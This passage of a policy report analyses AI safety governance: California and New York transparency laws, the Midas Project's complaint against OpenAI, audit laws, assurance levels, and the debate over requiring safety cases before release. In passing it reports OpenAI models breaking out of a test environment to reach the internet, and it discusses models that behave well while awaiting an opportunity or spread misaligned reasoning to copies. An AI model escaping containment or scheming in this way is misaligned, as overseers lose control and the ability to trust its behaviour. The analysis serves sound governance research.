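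| Acceptable risk | Stated in the case, often following a legal standard | Largely the developer's own criteria | The developer's own thresholds |
| Outside check | Often a regulator's assessment | Independent evaluators for many new models, and the Commission's powers | A statement of how far outsiders were involved |
| Updating | When the system or evidence changes, and at scheduled reviews | When the justification weakens | A report for each new or substantially modified model, and a yearly review of the framework in New York |
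| Publication | Varies by industry | A public summary of the framework | The framework and transparency report, with redactions |

The state laws inform the public better than many safety regimes do. Anyone can read a company's framework and notice when the company seems not to have followed it. But a reader of a transparency report may learn that a model passed a test without learning why the test matters.

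New York's office may consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so it could perhaps ask for the reasoning behind a risk assessment without a new law.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. All three came out after the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. (The framework also covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's approach to it is still exploratory.)

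OpenAI had published assessments under its older *Preparedness Framework*, and these gave Astra its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project objected that this framework does not assess loss of control. The omission was awkward for OpenAI, which had disclosed in July that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the *Preparedness Framework* was the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations.

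The wording of the newer framework gives OpenAI a partial defence. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but it does not clearly promise to publish a tier for every model. It also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

The defence is weaker on the missing assessment than on the missing tiers. According to the framework, OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made that estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary. If it didn't, it may have broken its own framework, which is also a violation. OpenAI might answer that other tests in its system cards cover the same risks, a claim someone would have to evaluate.

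That decision belongs to California's attorney general, not the Midas Project. The attorney general enforces the penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Three violations would therefore cost at most $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

The complaint against OpenAI concerns only whether the company kept its word, so even a ruling against the company would not establish whether Astra was too dangerous to release. In a safety case, the missing assessment would have left part of the argument visibly unsupported, and a regulator could have asked about it before release.

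The dispute also shows that a law penalising companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. OpenAI, for example, writes in its framework only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

### Who may audit a developer

On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws about independent checks, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires an AI developer to have an audit.

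California's SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and application rules. The scheme is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

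A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Developers who volunteer for an audit may benefit if someone sues over harm from an AI system, because an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the agency first. The term means an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a company's risk estimate is correct, like those METR wrote, might therefore fall outside the law.

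CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final rules and earlier drafts. An auditor must give the company a report with the results, the evidence for them and, where appropriate, ways to correct each deficiency. The report must also state what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in evidence or access.

Auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Someone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. An early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired afterwards could still be tempted to be lenient.

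Illinois has gone further with an AI safety law, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, that requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of these developers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor can therefore read passages that are hidden from outside readers. But the audit concerns compliance with the law's requirements for frameworks, so a company could pass by faithfully following a framework that accepts too much risk.

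Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws were only a first step towards audit requirements. If she is right, legislators will have to decide how much an auditor must see before anyone relies on the audit.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

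- **AAL-1:** The auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. This is the best of current practice.
- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements, and can say more about risks across the company.
- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks.
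- **AAL-4:** The auditor can also rule out significant deception by the company.

If a developer reports three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other systems, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the list and examine how the company responded. An AAL-2 auditor might ask for the underlying transcripts, as METR did with Anthropic. An AAL-4 auditor would need a way to establish that the company had not hidden other incidents. The company could still have missed some by honest mistake, as Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts.

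The levels measure confidence in the audit, not the company's safety. An AAL-4 audit could conclude with very high confidence that a developer was taking unacceptable risks.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. This means no audit could currently rule out serious deception by a determined developer.

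They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically re-examine slow-changing matters such as governance, review major changes as they happened, and use software to monitor the rest. They ask for stricter independence rules than California's, with waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. They would also set up a body to audit the auditors.

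### Government examiners and voluntary testing

Another proposal would station government staff inside the companies. *The Frontier Scenario*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, illustrates the group's plan with a fictional developer, Unicorn AI, under a fictional federal law. In the scenario, a team of 10 to 12 examiners works at the company permanently, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest American banks. They read internal test results and records of who raised which concerns, but do not approve research or make product decisions.

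Such examiners could notice things that an annual auditor would miss. In the group's example, an evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly takes two, and the lead examiner asks why. The company also reports every quarter how much of its research is done by AI, and the examiners make their own estimate. They would ask about a large difference between the two.

A separate government team tests a version of each finished model without its safeguards. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a model internally, and the testers normally have 30 days. In the story, they find that the model has crossed a cyber threshold, although Unicorn's own tests had placed it just below. Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan, and suspends internal use because its own framework requires it to.

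Under this plan, a regulator would have to approve the framework against minimum standards before the company could rely on it, which would remove a weakness in the state laws. But the story is fiction, and the supporters of the plan who wrote it gave it competent examiners and a cooperative company. Real examiners who spend years at one company might come to see problems as the company does. Unicorn's dispute also stays confidential, whereas the Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI's framework and system cards are public.

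Britain relies on voluntary cooperation instead, as in the AI Security Institute's tests of the Astra models. Voluntary testing can start without new legislation, and a developer may share more with scientists than with officials who could penalise it. But the developer can also refuse access, or grant it too late for the results to affect a release. An embedded examiner would not need the developer's permission, and an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to the documents.

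## Should a safety case decide whether an AI system may be built or released?

None of the AI laws described above makes a developer wait until someone outside the company has accepted its safety case. Some researchers and developers want such a rule. The usual version would bar a company from releasing a model until independent reviewers had accepted the argument that it was safe enough. A stricter version would also bar further training of the model. Westover (2026) opposes the idea in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* ("pacing" means deliberately slowing AI development). In the version Westover describes, a company that fails to convince its auditors must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

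### Who supports it

The idea goes back to two papers from 2024. Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to argue that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use was below a limit, such as 0.1 per cent. Auditors would keep checking after release and withdraw permission if new evidence undermined the case. Buhl and colleagues sketched a case with a much stricter limit, in which the system's chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people had to be below 1 in 10 million a year. They asked developers to commit to using safety cases in release decisions, but asked governments only to consider using them in future regulation.

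OpenAI made a similar proposal in late 2026. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that adequate safeguards were in place before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not decided where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check, so nobody can apply the rule yet.

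Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants American law to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also wants a speed limit on AI that improves itself, so he evidently doesn't expect the assessments to be enough. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released. A test result is harder to dispute than a safety case, but it shows only how the model did on that test.

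### The argument for the rule

The case for the rule needs four premises:

1. The developer has the burden of proof. Without good reason to think a model is safe enough, it should not go ahead.
2. A structured safety case shows whether the developer has met that burden.
3. Reviewers can tell a good case from a bad one.
4. If the reviewers refuse, the developer will stop.

It also assumes that a refusal at the point of release, or between training runs, comes early enough to prevent the harm.

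### Who has to prove what

The least disputed point is that the developer should bear the burden of proof. Greenblatt's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published by Redwood Research, agrees on political grounds, because evidence about the most serious risks will probably be sparse and companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. A lack of evidence would allow companies to proceed if critics had to prove danger, but it is a reason to wait if developers have to prove safety.

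Developers have already acted on part of this principle. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. Because of this uncertainty, all three added safeguards, but they still released the models.

A strict burden of proof becomes a ban if nobody can meet it. Westover lists this among the lesser objections, noting that a long halt would delay the benefits of AI and might let an adversary build powerful systems first. Westover mainly fears that reviewers will let dangerous models through. Either could happen, depending on how strictly reviewers applied the rule.

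### Can anyone write a convincing case for a dangerous model?

According to Westover, nobody yet knows how to show convincingly, "even in theory", that a dangerously capable model is safe. Clymer and colleagues had already seen much of the difficulty. They divided safety arguments into four kinds and expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful:

| Kind of argument | What the developer claims | The difficulty |
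|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The claim is false once the model is capable enough |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model or its users from causing one | Testers must find the best attacks before someone else does |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but will behave as intended | It may misbehave only in rare situations, or behave well while it waits for an opportunity |
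| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | Someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy |

Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three.

Researchers have outlined such arguments, so "even in theory" goes a little too far. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on training an AI agent through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find mistakes. The developer would have to show that the agent is good at debate, that an agent good at debate is mostly honest, that the agent will not become much less honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The paper lists research problems that must be solved before the argument becomes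 compelling, so no developer could use it today.

The answer also depends on which danger the safety case addresses. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of researchers' opinions, quotes Joshua Clymer as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic could give high assurance against misuse of their models for chemical and biological weapons. Clymer noted that Anthropic's safeguards had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by fairly skilled testers. However, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could get past models' safeguards about half the time.

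For AI far beyond human ability, Clymer did not expect high assurance for at least five years, but thought that more than 90 per cent confidence was possible. The argument is a chain. People trust a first system on limited tasks, that system helps to build and vouch for a second, and so on up to superintelligence. With ten such steps, each would have to be about 99 per cent reliable:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

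That would still leave a 10 per cent chance that the trust was misplaced. If misplaced trust led to catastrophe, the risk would be 100 times the 0.1 per cent limit that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example.

### Where does the system end?

Before any of these arguments can begin, safety engineers have to draw a boundary around the system and define the conditions in which it is meant to work. If they draw the boundary too narrowly, they miss risks that they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. Long, a doctoral student among the safety engineers at York, thinks that both steps lead to unsolved scientific questions when the system is a highly capable AI (*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, 2026). Researchers study these questions under the name "agent foundations", which covers what an agent is and how it relates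 to its surroundings.

The boundary of an AI agent is harder to draw than that of an insulin pump, which stays inside its casing. Suppose a company's agent writes a program, rents a server to run it and asks an employee to approve a payment. The program did not exist when the developer wrote the safety case. If it counts as part of the system, the developer has to argue about software that nobody has seen. If it counts as part of the surroundings, the safety case may leave out the way the agent does harm.

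Long's objection is probably weaker for training than for release. A developer can cut a training run off from the internet and list everything the model can reach, so the system has a fairly clear boundary. But the developer still has to show that the model can't cross it, and some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026. After release there may be no such boundary, because customers connect the model to whatever they like.

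### What writing a safety case does to its authors

Like Leveson, Greenblatt worries that people asked to argue that something is safe will reason badly about it. Greenblatt thinks the effect is worse at AI companies, because a company would very likely proceed even if it couldn't make a good case, and would want the document to present the company favorably.

Greenblatt would have companies publish risk reports that set out the strongest evidence on both sides. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and risks that the evidence can't rule out. It would not have to include a verdict. Outside experts without financial ties to the company would comment on the risk and on what the company had redacted. The report could include a safety case, as long as it also included criticism of that case.

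A reader commenting on the essay doubts that a new name would make writers franker about extreme dangers. Anthropic already calls its documents risk reports, and METR still found one of their conclusions inadequately supported. Writers' incentives may therefore matter more than the document's name.

Clymer reports the opposite experience, that working on safety cases made the dangers clearer. One example was a model that turns against people too rarely for tests to show, then passes the argument that convinced it to every other copy. Clymer proposed using a variety of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way. This is one researcher's account, and Clymer was not defending a product under a deadline. Despite this experience, Clymer now prefers risk reports in the near term because they take less work and are easier to get adopted.

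### Can reviewers tell a good case from a bad one?

Westover expects reviewers to rely on unprincipled judgement, because nobody has a mature method for assessing these risks. Without a clear standard, reviewers could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Hazards Forum, even offshore inspectors are inconsistent after more than thirty years of practice.

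Buhl and colleagues count the lack of fixed rules as an advantage, because a developer can use whatever methods suit a new system. Clymer and colleagues wanted to turn safety cases into hard standards where possible, which would make favouritism more difficult. Feakins and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of a method designed to be flexible. Regulators would have to decide how much flexibility to give up for firmer standards.

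Pressure makes the problem worse, since a company can revise a rejected case and try again. Suppose a model is dangerous, and reviewers wrongly accept any one version of its safety case 20 per cent of the time. If the company submits five versions that only improve the wording, and the reviewers judge each one afresh, the chance that they accept at least one is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Reviewers could reduce this chance by recording earlier objections and refusing to reopen the case without new evidence. Otherwise, the company would eventually have what Westover calls a "stamp of approval" and could continue with more confidence than before. Haddon-Cave called the same thing in military aviation "paper safety".

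### Would a company obey a refusal?

Greenblatt does not expect a poor safety case to provoke strong action by itself. One reason is competition. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

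Another reason is that a refusal will often be debatable. Irving (2026), discussing promises to pause under certain conditions in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, observes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. A safety case that three reviewers call weak and two call adequate is ambiguous evidence.

At present the company usually makes the final decision. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's policy, notes that the company's risk report informs the decision to release a model but does not automatically determine it. Companies can also change their own limits. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI added costly monitoring at the same time, so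 the rewrite wasn't simply a relaxation. But an outside reviewer could not hold OpenAI to a limit that the company was free to change.

OpenAI has also shown that a leading developer can stop. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and says that this hurt its competitive position. But it did so voluntarily, without an order from a reviewer.

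A law would change a company's incentives more than a promise would. It could ban releasing a model without an accepted safety case, much as British law bans running an offshore installation without one. Buck Shlegeris, one of the sceptics quoted in the survey, thinks AI safety researchers spend too much time on scenarios in which there is enough political will for such burdensome measures.

### Would a refusal come in time?

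Westover compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. If a developer's models would have taken six months to go from a warning level to a dangerous one, doubling the pace of development leaves three months. METR's October review of Anthropic came out about that long after the date it assessed.

Some dangers don't depend on release. A thief could steal a model, or the methods for building it, from a company that had never released a model without permission. A rule about release also gives companies a reason to keep powerful models to themselves and to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly, so the public would know less about what AI can do. Westover thinks other companies and countries will find a promise to stop later much less convincing than an actual halt.

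Requiring an accepted safety case before further training would solve part of the problem, because reviewers could stop a dangerous model from being built. But they would have to judge a model that nobody could test yet, and the company's secrets would still be worth stealing.

Westover would rather limit research directly, for example by banning the use of any model less than six months old for AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable. They estimate that capping that share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. An auditor could measure computing power more easily than safety, but the cap would treat harmless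 and dangerous projects alike.

A national cap would have limits too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. A safety-case rule in only one country would have the same limit.

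### Do AI safety cases start too late?

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but object that AI researchers usually base them on tests of a finished model. They want developers to start the case at the design stage, as other industries do, and use it to decide what to build.

For an AI model, this could mean changing the training data so that the model learns less about biological weapons. Managers might also reject a design that performed better but left the people monitoring the model unable to see its reasoning. Those choices would be hard to undo by the time of release.

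Feakins and colleagues also dislike proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case", because the stages of development affect one another. An AI developer could still have several decision points by keeping one safety case and producing a report on it at each milestone, as military projects do. Feakins and colleagues also disagree with researchers who imply that evidence about a company's organisation and training culture matters only for weak models. They think it may matter more as models become harder to understand.

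Starting the safety case at the design stage answers some of the sceptics' objections. Reviewers can object long before the final decision, and developers would have to gather evidence of risk as they work, which is much of what Greenblatt wants.

Feakins and colleagues concede more of Westover's central objection than they answer. They agree that current AI safety cases fall short of what other industries would accept. Starting the safety case earlier helps aircraft engineers partly because they can usually predict how a design change will affect the aircraft. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so they could record every choice carefully and still not know whether those choices had made the model safe. Feakins and colleagues also write that if no relevant technique carries over from other industries, the original reason for using safety cases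 for AI disappears. Long, who works in the same tradition, doubts that the techniques will carry over until researchers have solved some of the underlying problems.

### What would count as evidence against each side

Researchers could test the reviewers by giving them a mix of sound safety cases and cases with serious planted faults, while company staff argued for approving all of them. If the reviewers accepted many of the faulty cases, supporters of the rule should stop assuming that reviewers can tell the difference. If they rejected nearly all the faulty cases and accepted most of the sound ones, Westover should worry less about stamps of approval.

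The trial would have to be fairly large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that reviewers accept fewer than 5 per cent of faulty cases, they would have to reject 59 in a row:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of fault that the researchers had thought to plant.

A real refusal to approve a model's release would best test whether companies obey. Supporters would be wrong about this if the developer released the model anyway, found more lenient reviewers or got the rule changed, and Greenblatt would be wrong if the refusal delayed a valuable model for months while competitors released theirs.

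Westover's claim that nobody can make a compelling safety case would be disproved if a developer made one for a plainly dangerous model and hostile experts with full access could not refute it. The lack of such a case does not prove supporters of requiring one wrong, because they would say that the developer should wait. Their position would be weaker if regulators grew tired of waiting and lowered the standard.

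If Greenblatt's objection about reasoning is right, a team writing a safety case will find fewer dangers than a similar team writing a risk report on the same model. If the first team found as many, the objection would be much weaker. Feakins and colleagues would have reason to reconsider their view if developers who began their safety cases at the design stage made the same decisions as those who only tested finished models. Two teams could test Long's objection by separately drawing the boundary of the same AI agent and listing its hazards. Close agreement would suggest that engineers can manage without first solving the theoretical problems, though both teams might have missed the same thing.
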